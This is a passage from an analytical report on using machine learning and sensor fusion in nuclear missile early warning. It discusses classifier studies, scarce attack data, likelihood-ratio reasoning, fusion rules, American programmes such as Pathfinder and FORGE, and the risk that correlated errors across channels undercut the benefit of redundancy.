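Most other research relies on simulated flights. *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch* (Eckert, 2020) compares two kinds of classifier on data with artificial radar noise added. *Semi-Supervised Multiclass Classification with Novelty Detection Using Support Vector Machines* (Dove, 2024) describes a program that sorts missiles into known types and flags any that fit none of them. *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation*, by Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues,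 presents a neural network that infers a missile's design from its path. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Classify Hypersonic Vehicle Trajectories*, Nguyen, Comer and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to distinguish several hypersonic gliders from a ballistic re-entry vehicle, the casing that protects a warhead as it falls back through the air. A rocket accelerates the gliders to more than five times the speed of sound before they steer through the upper atmosphere.

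| Study | Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dichter | Identify the rocket and its destination | 122 real launches | About 12% errors on each task |
| Eckert | Identify intermediate-range missiles | Simulated flights and radar noise | No errors with the better classifier |
| Dove | Identify known missiles and flag unknown ones | Simulated flights | More than 90% correct |
| Larkin and colleagues | Infer a missile's design | 8,000 simulated flights | Accurate for some features, ambiguous for others |
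| Nguyen and colleagues | Tell gliders from a re-entry vehicle | Estimates of flight conditions, presumably simulated | Accuracy rose as the flight went on |

Eckert's classifier got a perfect score separating the simulated missiles, even with noise. The training and test flights were both simulated, so the score does not show that real missiles differ from one another in the same way. The tasks in the table also differ too much to rank the programs by their scores.

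### Learning about attacks that have never happened

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have no recording of one. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) treats this as a serious obstacle to machine learning in early warning. Developers would have to train on simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. That intelligence could be wrong, and there might be too few real events to reveal the mistake. The paper gives the example of a system that has learned too narrowly from Russian and Chinese missiles and misclassifies a new North Korean one.

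Training data is less scarce for missiles than for attacks. Countries with nuclear weapons test their missiles, and a missile has the same engines in a test as in an attack, so a classifier can learn to recognise many ICBMs from real launches. But tests usually involve one or a few missiles flying from a test site toward an empty target area. They provide no examples of hundreds of missiles leaving operational silos toward another country.

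Mixing real and simulated examples can train a classifier to tell recordings from simulations rather than benign launches from attacks. Suppose that every benign launch in the training data is a recording and every attack is a simulation. The easiest difference to learn might be some trace of the simulation, such as noise that is slightly too regular. The classifier would do very well in tests with the same mixture, but it could call a real attack benign because the data would lack that trace.

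Engineers can reduce this risk by simulating benign launches too. They can also train the classifier only to identify the rocket, which it can learn partly from real tests, and use separate rules and human judgment to decide whether a launch is an attack. The second approach seems safer, but it gives machine learning a smaller role than some advocates want.

### How far physics can replace examples

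Advocates can reply that rockets follow well-understood physical laws, so engineers don't need to watch an attack to know how the missiles would fly. Hruby and Miller suggest that physical models of how rockets burn their fuel could supply infrared signatures for new or seldom-tested missiles. This reply is stronger for some kinds of missile than for others.

Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, gravity determines nearly all of its remaining path. A computer can therefore calculate the impact point from the missile's position and velocity without machine learning, even if nobody has observed that type of missile before.

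While the engine is running, someone must also estimate when it will stop, which depends on the missile's design and fuel. Physics helps less with this estimate. The ambiguities Larkin and colleagues found suggest that missiles of different designs can fly very similar paths. A simulator can model all of those designs, but only intelligence or earlier tests can show which ones another country has built.

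Physics constrains gliders much less, because they can steer later in their flight. Their flight begins exactly like a ballistic missile launch, according to *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator*, the manual for a program that models them. Wright and Fetter calculate that one glider, starting its glide at 6.5 kilometres per second, could travel more than 6,000 kilometres and turn as much as 1,400 kilometres to the side. That area could include several countries, some of them with nuclear weapons.

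A classifier might narrow this area by learning how gliders usually manoeuvre, but there are few real flights to learn from, so researchers commonly use simulations. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes an earlier neural network that learned from simulated data to predict a glider's skipping path with acceptable errors. Hruby and Miller accept that accurate models could help, but do not think synthetic data can replace large amounts of real data. They add that a system could predict the target better by watching for longer, but this would leave leaders less time to respond.

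Many missiles also fall between a glider and a purely ballistic missile. Dunham (2020) surveyed Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean missiles and found that most that might threaten the United States can manoeuvre to some degree. American guidance still describes many of them as ballistic. A classifier trained with those labels would learn the wrong categories, and a simulator that modelled these missiles as ballistic would predict the wrong impact points.

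New missile types are also a problem, because a classifier normally has to choose among the types it knows. Dove's program can answer "unknown" instead, and it remained more than 90 per cent accurate overall in tests with shorter flight records and missing data. A crew would still have to decide what an unknown rocket was doing. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 posed this problem, and so would a new missile on its first flight in a war.

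A program can also return a list of possible types instead of a single one. *Conformal prediction for hypersonic flight vehicle classification* (Xi, Zhuang and Chen, 2022) applies a method that guarantees how often the list will contain the correct type. If the designers set that rate at 95 per cent, the program might return one type for a clear case and three for a doubtful one. For a warning crew, "satellite launcher or ICBM" would be more useful than a confident wrong answer. But the guarantee assumes that new flights come from the same population as those used to calibrate the program, and a new type of missile would break that assumption.

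### Nuclear or conventional

Hruby and Miller write that a well-trained system could tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one better and faster than people can. They think the ability to distinguish a nuclear attack from a conventional one, or from something unexpected, is perhaps the most stabilising result of combining AI with advanced sensors. Leaders who knew that an incoming missile carried ordinary explosives would have much less reason to fire nuclear weapons. However, Hruby and Miller do not describe the signal that would reveal the difference, and no sensor in today's warning systems appears to provide one.

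Nuclear warheads emit far too little radiation to detect at these distances. If a warhead containing a few kilograms of plutonium emits 400,000 neutrons per second, a one-square-metre detector 1,000 kilometres away in space would receive about one of them a year. Wright and Fetter report that nobody has developed a technical way to tell whether even a satellite carries a nuclear warhead, though satellites may stay in orbit for years. There are proposals for inspecting suspicious satellites.

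Radar can measure a warhead's size, shape and spin, and an infrared sensor can measure its warmth. How quickly the warhead slows as it re-enters the atmosphere gives some information about its weight, but re-entry begins only shortly before impact. Engineers can also give a conventional warhead the same shape and weight as a nuclear one. If the two produce the same measurements, a classifier cannot tell them apart, however many examples it has.

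Classifiers have done well at the similar-sounding task of picking out a re-entry vehicle from pieces of booster and other debris. At Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Resch trained a neural network to do this for interceptors, using simulated infrared signatures. It found the re-entry vehicle in 97 per cent of cases and mistook another object for one in 5 per cent. The sensor can measure differences in how debris and re-entry vehicles tumble and cool, but a re-entry vehicle's contents don't produce differences like these.

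A classifier could still infer the type of warhead from the type of missile. López García writes that countries develop and maintain ICBMs almost exclusively to deliver nuclear warheads, so an ICBM's warhead is very likely nuclear. This inference doesn't work for missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In November 2024, Russia fired Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it carried no nuclear warheads.

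For such missiles, the evidence would have to come from before the launch. Satellite pictures might show crews moving warheads out of a nuclear storage site, and machine learning could help analysts search those pictures. Hruby and Miller's claim could therefore be partly true, but the improvement would come from intelligence about launch preparations, not from better analysis of the missile's flight.

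### Why the sensor data do not contain the intent

Hayes quotes a STRATCOM manual that defines a threat as any missile event that could threaten North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, national security interests or allies. A program could apply most of this definition well, since it depends on where the missile might land. But the definition also covers a test that might go off course, and the Soviet training launch of March 1980 would have met it.

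The likelihood ratio shows how sensor data and political context fit together. Before looking at the data, an officer has some idea of how probable an attack is. Multiplying the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

odds of attack after the data = odds of attack before the data × likelihood ratio

Suppose a single missile flies toward North America, and this observation is 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in a benign launch. If the odds of an attack were one in a million beforehand, they rise to one in a thousand, and the launch is almost certainly benign. If a severe crisis had already raised the odds to one in a thousand, the same observation makes them even. Even if a classifier estimated the factor of 1,000 perfectly, the right conclusion would still depend on the prior odds, which don't come from the sensors.

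Nobody can measure the probability of a nuclear missile attack from past attacks, because there have been none. Officers estimate it from diplomatic reports, troop movements, announced exercises and their understanding of the other government. Horowitz and colleagues observe that automated systems often lack people's flexibility to respond to events in their broader context. Programmers could feed political reports into the classifier, but it would have no past attacks from which to learn how much weight to give each report.

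Simulated attacks can even reflect a political judgement about how a country would attack. If programmers assume, as Petrov did in 1983, that an attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and they simulate attacks of that size, a classifier trained on those simulations would treat an attack with five as unlikely. It would then tend to dismiss a real attack by a country with few missiles. Officers can reconsider this assumption during a crisis if they know the classifier was trained on it.

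### Announcing launches in advance

Governments can reduce false alarms without machine learning by announcing benign launches beforehand. According to Wright and Fetter, notices to pilots about satellite launches appear two or more days ahead. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile.

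A crew can check whether a detected rocket left the site announced in a notice, at the announced time and in the announced direction. If it did, it is probably the expected rocket. The check needs no training data, and anyone can see why a rocket passed or failed. The notice also gives the crew the launching country's stated intention, which no sensor can measure. The country could lie, but Wright and Fetter think that having to publish a notice days ahead would hamper an attack disguised as a satellite launch.

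American crews already plan for friendly launches in this way. The manual that Hayes analyses sorts domestic and cooperative launches by whether the sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. Research rockets have their own category, for launches the sensors might detect but probably will not.

Space launches are still few enough for people to check each one. The United States, China and Russia made 303 launches in 2025, fewer than one a day, and 193 of them were American. If the total doubled again, it would still be under two a day. Launches often slip by hours or days, so somebody must keep the list of scheduled launches current, but this is ordinary clerical work.

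Notices have to reach the right people, however. Norway had announced its 1995 research rocket in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. Fixing that failure would have been cheaper than training a classifier and more likely to work, because a notice is just as useful when the rocket is unfamiliar.

Notices help much less with missiles fired in war. Hayes's figure for a quiet shift at Buckley is many times the rate of space launches, so most of the rockets crews detect must be something else. Countries rarely announce an attack, though Russia did warn the United States shortly before it fired the Oreshnik, through a channel the two countries maintain to reduce nuclear risks. For most wartime launches, a crew has only the sensor data and its knowledge of the war. A classifier that quickly identified a short-range missile could show that it could not reach North America,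 whatever the people who fired it intended.

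## Combining satellites, radars and other sensors

A program that analyses one satellite's data can use only what that satellite measures. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, or the conclusions drawn from each, into one assessment, which can settle cases that no single sensor could. Few harmless events resemble a missile in both infrared satellite and radar data. When both sensors report a missile, the probability of an attack depends on how reliable each sensor is and how likely an attack was before the reports.

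### Multiplying the evidence

An officer who has used a satellite report to update the odds of an attack can start from the new odds and repeat the calculation for the radar:

odds of attack after both reports = odds before × satellite's likelihood ratio × radar's likelihood ratio

If two sensors err independently, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. The probability that both report during an attack is the product of their separate probabilities, and the same is true for a harmless event. Dividing the first product by the second gives the product of the two likelihood ratios. If a single cause can make both sensors err, multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence.

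Suppose the odds that any given event is an attack are 1:10,000,000. Each sensor reports 95 per cent of attacks and 0.095 per cent of harmless events, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A satellite report raises the odds to 1:10,000, and a matching radar report raises them to 1:10. There would then be one real attack for every ten false alarms, so the probability of an attack is about 9 per cent.

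The Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month helps show why the probability is so low. At that rate, odds of one in ten million per event would mean one attack about every 128 years. Both sensors would wrongly report the same harmless event as an attack about once every 14 years, and both would report a real attack about once every 142 years.

The table shows the probability of an attack when every sensor has a ratio of 1,000 and all of them report one.

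| Odds beforehand | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in ten million | 0.01% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 99.99% |

A crisis that makes an attack a hundred times more likely therefore makes the same two reports probably true instead of probably false. A third sensor has an even larger effect, and it need not be as good as the others. One that reports 60 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless events has a ratio of only 60, but it would still raise the probability of an attack from 9 to 86 per cent. *Sensor fusion for bimodal generalized likelihood ratio test with unknown noise variances* (2013) similarly found, for two sensors with a combined false alarm probability of 1 per cent, that adding even a relatively weak detector could improve detection significantly.

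A learned classifier can help by raising one of the ratios. If it removed 80 per cent of the satellite's false reports and no real ones, the satellite's ratio would rise from 1,000 to 5,000. Two matching reports would then mean a 33 per cent chance of attack instead of 9 per cent, provided the satellite's remaining errors were still independent of the radar's.

### Requiring agreement or accepting any report

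Many systems use a simpler rule that counts how many sensors report an attack. The next table shows how several such rules perform with the same invented sensors and 78,000 events a year.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, used alone | 95% | 74 a year |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 148 a year |
| Both of two | 90.25% | 1 in 14 years |
| Any of three | 99.99% | 222 a year |
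| Two of three | 99.3% | 1 in 5 years |
| All three | 85.7% | 1 in 15,000 years |

Requiring two sensors to agree cuts false alarms about a thousandfold compared with using one, but nearly doubles the share of attacks missed. Accepting a report from either sensor doubles the false alarms but misses only one attack in 400. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree reduces both kinds of error. Misses matter most for small attacks, because an attack with hundreds of missiles would give each sensor hundreds of chances to detect something.

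American commanders in effect start a conference based on one sensor's data, and use the second sensor to decide how much confidence to report. This avoids some of the missed events that Nuño and Standley described, but one sensor's mistake can still wake senior officials.

*Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) points out that engineers can apply the counting rule without knowing how well each sensor performs. If they do know, they can do better by giving more weight to the more reliable sensors. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives the best rule for independent yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum whose weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

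Engineers call this the Chair-Varshney rule. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), it requires each sensor's performance, the prior probabilities and how serious each kind of error is. Engineers can avoid specifying the last two by setting an acceptable false alarm rate and detecting as much as possible within it. They can also update the ratio after each report and decide as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. This suits missile warning because satellite and radar reports arrive minutes apart.

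Missing performance data is a bigger problem. Crews can count false alarms every day, but nobody has measured how often the sensors would detect a nuclear attack. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) tested rules for combining sensor reports when the detection rate is unknown, using simulated networks of weak sensors with noisy radio links. One rule needed about 30 sensors to detect 80 per cent of targets, while another needed about 43. A missile warning system has fewer and much better sensors, so this difference would not carry over directly, but the choice of rule matters when engineers have to guess the detection rate.

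### Raw data, features or verdicts

*Decision Level Fusion* (2018) defines three levels at which engineers can combine sensors. They can merge the raw data before looking for a target, extract features from each sensor's data and merge those, or decide separately from each sensor's data whether a target is present and merge the decisions. *A Method for Target Detection Based on Mmw Radar and Vision Fusion* (2024), which deals with radar and cameras, rates merging decisions as the easiest method and the least computationally demanding, but low in accuracy. It rates merging features as intermediate in difficulty, computation and accuracy.

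Combining yes-or-no verdicts from each sensor loses accuracy because a verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence was. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) notes that *n* sensors that each answer yes or no can produce at most 2ⁿ different likelihood ratios, so two sensors can produce at most four. Suppose a satellite and a radar each report only when their likelihood ratio exceeds 1,000, and a faint missile produces a ratio of 300 on both. Neither sensor reports it, even though the combined ratio of 90,000 is much stronger evidence than a single report at 1,000. Sending the ratios instead of the verdicts would solve this without merging raw data.

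Machine learning can also improve the way a system combines its sensors' results. *Life detection strategy based on infrared vision and ultra-wideband radar data fusion* (2019) describes a neural network for finding survivors that uses sensor results from a period of time instead of a single moment. A warning system could similarly learn to give more weight to a radar report that follows a satellite report by the right number of minutes.

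Combining **features** preserves more of the evidence than combining each sensor's final classification. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps* (2024) describes a system that recognises drones with a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar. Researchers trained a separate neural network for each sensor. They then trained another network to classify drones using features from a middle layer of each one, about 75,000 numbers from the two cameras and 1,664 from the radar. Such a network can learn patterns across sensors that the separate classifications leave out, but it needs many examples recorded by all the sensors at once.

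Raw data offers the most information when several sensors measure the same thing at the same time. If two satellites with independent noise each record a plume at four times their typical noise, the plume will be about 5.7 times the noise when their signals are added. A detector with a threshold of five times the noise would miss the plume on either satellite alone but detect it in the combined signal. The images must line up closely, and the satellites must send down the faint signals that some designs discard on board.

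Agencies must also be willing to share their data. According to isstracker.pl's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset*, Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman told a conference in March 2026 that organisations with useful sensors don't necessarily want to share raw data, partly because of classification.

Results from cars and drones carry over poorly to a satellite and a radar watching an ICBM, because cameras and radars on the ground usually observe an object at the same time. An ICBM's engines burn out within the first few minutes of flight, and on Blair's schedule the radars detect the missile only between minutes 10 and 15, so the satellite and radar usually can't measure it at the same time. Software can instead use the satellite data to predict when and where the missile should rise above the radar's horizon, then check whether the radar detects it there. This is a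 physics calculation, and machine learning would mainly help by improving the prediction and judging how closely the radar detection matches it.

Adding more programs is also no substitute for adding more sensors. *A large comparison of feature-based approaches for buried target classification* (2017) combined the verdicts of several programs that analysed data from the same ground-penetrating radar. Performance levelled off after two sets of features were combined, and the combination performed about as well as the best single set along the whole ROC curve. The programs were all interpreting the same echoes, so combining them added little new evidence.

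Merging separate verdicts also helps when a sensor fails. If something blocks a car's camera, the system can fall back on the radar's detections, as *Radar-Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains. Some systems that merge data earlier use radar to choose which parts of a camera image to examine. *MmWave Radar and Vision Fusion for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that the number of usable radar points then directly affects the final result, so if the radar misses a target, the system may never properly examine that part of the image.

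Separate verdicts also let officers check one sensor against another. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports on exercises with experts from the five states recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participants stressed the value of separate early warning systems that do not rely only on the same AI data sources. For missile warning, the best compromise may be for each site to send its own likelihood ratio and keep the raw data available for a second analysis. That would retain most of the statistical benefit of fusion while still showing officers which sensor detected what.

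### Three American programmes

NORAD's Pathfinder program is the best-documented example, although it is mainly for air defence. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021). Sector staff had previously passed much of this information by telephone. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helped to build Pathfinder, said the program had saved minutes of the roughly 12 that officers would have to decide about an attack.

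Pathfinder's other aim is to miss fewer threats. In 2015 a man flew a gyrocopter, a small aircraft with a rotor, into the centre of Washington, and no single monitoring system fully detected it. When NORAD later ran Pathfinder on that day's data, the program found the gyrocopter easily. This shows that combining data can reveal an object that separate systems missed. But NORAD knew what to look for, and its commander did not say how many birds or patches of weather the program would have reported at the same settings on an ordinary day.

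The number could be large, because Pathfinder searches data that older systems ignored. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data* reports that commanders went from using 2 per cent of the data from radars in Canada and Alaska to using all of it. That includes signals the radars discard as clutter to avoid confusing the operator, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. With fifty times as much data, the software must reject harmless signals far more reliably to keep false alarms at their old level. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports that the command has since been moving to Maven, another data-sharing platform.

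FORGE, the ground system for American warning satellites, is closer to the fusion that advocates have in mind. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes plans to process all the satellite data centrally and eventually add data from the large warning radars. Officers could then use one system to match a detection from a SBIRS satellite with a radar track. The squadron that accepted FORGE's data processing in 2025 provides warning for forces overseas. The Space Force expects FORGE to support warning of an attack on North America by early 2027, about a year later than the contractor SciTec had planned in 2024.

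FORGE's stated aims are mostly sensitivity, speed and longer tracking, though Space Operations Command also lists accuracy. In a sponsored Breaking Defense interview, *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024), SciTec's David Simenc said the new satellites would produce "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms". Those satellites could be late, and GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) urges the agency building the low-orbit ones to be more realistic about delivery risks.

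The most ambitious plan for fusion is DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. In September 2026, DIU sought proposals for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but also bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Peck places the project in missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

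DIU wants accuracy as well as speed, but its call sets no limit on false alarms. It does require a confidence score for each alert, a record of where the data came from and an account of the software's reasoning.

A confidence score can mislead users who don't know the prior odds behind it. In the example with two sensors, the correct probability of an attack was 9 per cent. A program trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events would start from even odds instead of one in ten million, and from the same two reports it would calculate a confidence of 99.9999 per cent. Although the program would have weighed the sensor evidence correctly, an officer who took its score as the probability of an attack would be badly wrong. DIU asks companies to document their training data, which would let government evaluators detect this mistake. Reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the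 prior odds would prevent it.

| Programme | Main purpose | Stated position on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | Air defence, fewer missed threats and faster decisions | No published figure |
| FORGE | Missile warning, with greater sensitivity and longer tracking | Contractor expects more from new satellites |
| DIU's synthesis engine | Space threats and missile defence, with results in seconds | Better accuracy, but no numerical target |

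Reducing false alarms is not the main stated goal of any of the three. Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction does have that goal, but its published results cover tracks from one family of satellites, not data combined from satellites and radars.

Faster software would do little to speed up radar confirmation. Saving a few seconds of processing is useful, but the radar's report comes several minutes after the satellite's because the missile is below the radar's horizon until then. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of war by giving leaders more time. For an ICBM, most of any extra time would have to come from sensors that can detect the missile sooner after its engine stops, such as the planned tracking satellites.

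### When a second sensor detects nothing

Advocates argue that combining sensor data can also expose a false alarm, because a real missile should appear on more than one sensor. Hruby and Miller describe a case in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts had already observed preparations. Officers could warn leaders immediately and continue to check other sensors. If those sensors failed to confirm the missile's path or target, leaders could reconsider their options, since the alarm might be false.

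The likelihood ratio shows how much the lack of a second report is worth:

likelihood ratio of no report = probability of no report in an attack ÷ probability of no report without one

The radar in the example misses 5 per cent of attacks and reports nothing in almost all harmless events, so the absence of a report multiplies the odds of attack by about 0.05. If a satellite alarm had raised the odds to one in 10,000, a radar that detected nothing would lower them to one in 200,000. This twentyfold reduction is useful but much smaller than the thousandfold increase from a positive report. In a supposed attack with hundreds of missiles, detecting nothing would be far stronger evidence against an attack, because a working radar would be very unlikely to miss them all. In November 1979, officers had good reason to dismiss an apparent all-out attack because satellites had detected no launches.

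The argument fails when the second sensor could not have detected the missile. If the radar covers only half of the likely attack routes, the ratio rises from 0.05 to about 0.53, and the lack of a report roughly halves the odds. If the radar covers none of them, the ratio is 1 and the lack of a report does not change the odds. Russia's satellites had such a gap in 1995, so Russia could not use them to rule out a Trident launched from the ocean.

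Coverage also changes during the flight. A radar that would normally detect an ICBM 10 to 15 minutes after launch will not have seen it by minute 8, so the lack of a detection then is almost no evidence either way. By minute 15, it is strong evidence against an attack, but the president may already have started to decide. The delay is longer for hypersonic gliders because ground radars detect them later. Hruby and Miller mention a proposal for 24 satellites that would keep every missile in view of at least two sensors throughout the middle of its flight. If a second sensor then failed to confirm a detection, that would be stronger evidence of a false alarm than it is now.

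A fusion program must distinguish a radar that searched and found nothing from one that was switched off, disconnected or looking elsewhere. If engineers fill in missing radar data with zeros, a neural network may treat a broken radar as one that found nothing and dismiss a real attack. They can prevent this by giving the program each sensor's status and calculating whether that sensor should have detected the missile by then. For a ballistic missile, that calculation needs only the predicted path and the radar's range and horizon. For a glider that may have turned away from the radar, the program would have to consider many possible paths, and the lack of a detection might rule out only a few of them.

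## Finding errors that sensors and models share

Two matching reports are strong evidence of an attack only if the two sensors seldom make the same mistake about the same event. Critics expect that with machine learning, each channel (a sensor and the program that interprets its data) would give fewer false reports, but more of those reports would coincide. Whether these correlated errors would cancel the benefit of better classifiers depends on how strong the correlation is, and even a weak correlation may be enough.

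### How much correlation cancels the benefit

Suppose two channels each wrongly report a share *p* of harmless events as attacks. The correlation *r* between their errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same events. The chance that both err on a given harmless event is:

probability that both err = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the rate at which both channels would err together by chance alone, and the second is the excess over that rate. When errors are rare, *r* is roughly the probability that the second channel errs on an event that the first got wrong.

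In an invented example, two old channels with hand-written rules each err independently on one harmless event in 1,000, so both err on the same event once in a million. Two learned channels each err on only one in 10,000, but their errors have a correlation of 0.1, so both err on the same event about once in 100,000, ten times as often as the old pair.

| Pair of channels | Errors by each channel, per million harmless events | Errors by both at once |
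|---|---|---|
| Old, independent | 1,000 | 1 |
| Learned, independent | 100 | 0.01 |
| Learned, correlation 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Learned, correlation 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Learned, correlation 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

The break-even correlation is therefore about 0.01. At 6,500 harmless events a month and a correlation of 0.1, false alarms from at least one channel would fall from about 156 a year to 15, but false alarms from both channels would rise from one every 13 years to one every 15 months. Someone who counted only the first kind would see a tenfold improvement and miss the increase in the second.

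Ignoring the correlation also inflates the estimated probability of attack. If each learned channel detects 95 per cent of attacks and one event in ten million is an attack, the chance of an attack when both channels report one is about 0.9 per cent. An officer who multiplied the likelihood ratios as if the errors were independent would calculate 90 per cent.

### Where shared errors come from

Physically different sensors protect well against a problem that affects only one of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies sensor faults in self-driving cars, gives the example of direct sunlight blinding a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. Glint on a warning satellite is a similar case. The sensors are no longer independent when the fault is in something they share. Software can freeze or delay their data before another program combines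 it. A calibration error can shift the positions that a system calculates while each sensor still appears healthy.

Machine learning gives warning channels new ways to share errors. Suppose engineers labeled the satellite and radar recordings of each past event with the same crew verdict. If a crew had wrongly recorded a research rocket as a missile, both classifiers would learn that mistake. Models that share measurements can also make similar errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds this in models that predict house prices when they share the most predictive features.

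A shared simulator is harder to avoid, because nobody has recorded a nuclear attack. Engineers might simulate one missile flight and use it to generate both a plume to train the satellite's classifier and an echo to train the radar's. If they gave the simulated ICBMs too wide a range of engine burn times, both classifiers might mistake the same satellite launcher for an ICBM. A faulty update can also affect every channel at once if engineers install it everywhere on the same day.

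A single fusion model would combine the data from every sensor into one verdict. To match the old pair in the example, it would have to raise only one false alarm per million harmless events. It might achieve this, since it could learn to require evidence from both the satellite and the radar. But if its verdict were wrong, officers would have nothing to check it against unless they could also see each sensor's data separately.

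Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, applies this worry to the false alarm of November 1979. He argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in an attack. But the simulated attack was inside NORAD's computers, and the satellites showed nothing. An AI that read the satellite data directly could have exposed the error, while one that read only NORAD's processed data would probably have repeated it.

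Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that errors from flawed models could spread beyond the warning system through connected military systems, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped the information they receive. He describes how this could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers have faced the same problem. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

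For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a missile defence program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the programs succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed.

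The failure counts also show that shared failures were spread unevenly across pairs of programs, so an average correlation can hide one very bad pair among many good ones. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program also failed on all 323 of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one, but the correlation between them was about 0.59. Of the 162 possible pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together.

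About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

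Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original paper covered only one small program and concluded that separate versions may be less reliable together than theory predicts, not that they are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.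 Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote a bad one. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each, so voting helped much less when all three programs were of ordinary quality.

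These experiments apply most directly to the software around a classifier, such as code that converts coordinates or passes on messages. Every program in them also received the same input, whereas a satellite and a radar measure different things, which should make shared mistakes less common.

### How often learned models make the same errors

The most useful direct measurements of learned models for this question come from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. Using separate training images reduced the correlation between the networks' errors, but changing their design barely affected it. Giving five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a crude substitute for different sensors, lowered the correlation much more,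 to about 0.25. They caution that this result does not apply directly to sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

Different models can also fail together because the sensor has not recorded the information they need. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier to identify crops and other land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths for each pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. If each had independently misclassified 30 per cent of the pixels, fewer than one pixel would be expected to be misclassified by all ten. Of the wrong answers on those 1,779 pixels, 83 per cent mistook one particular land-cover class for another. Every classifier misclassified 1,156 of these pixels in all five runs.

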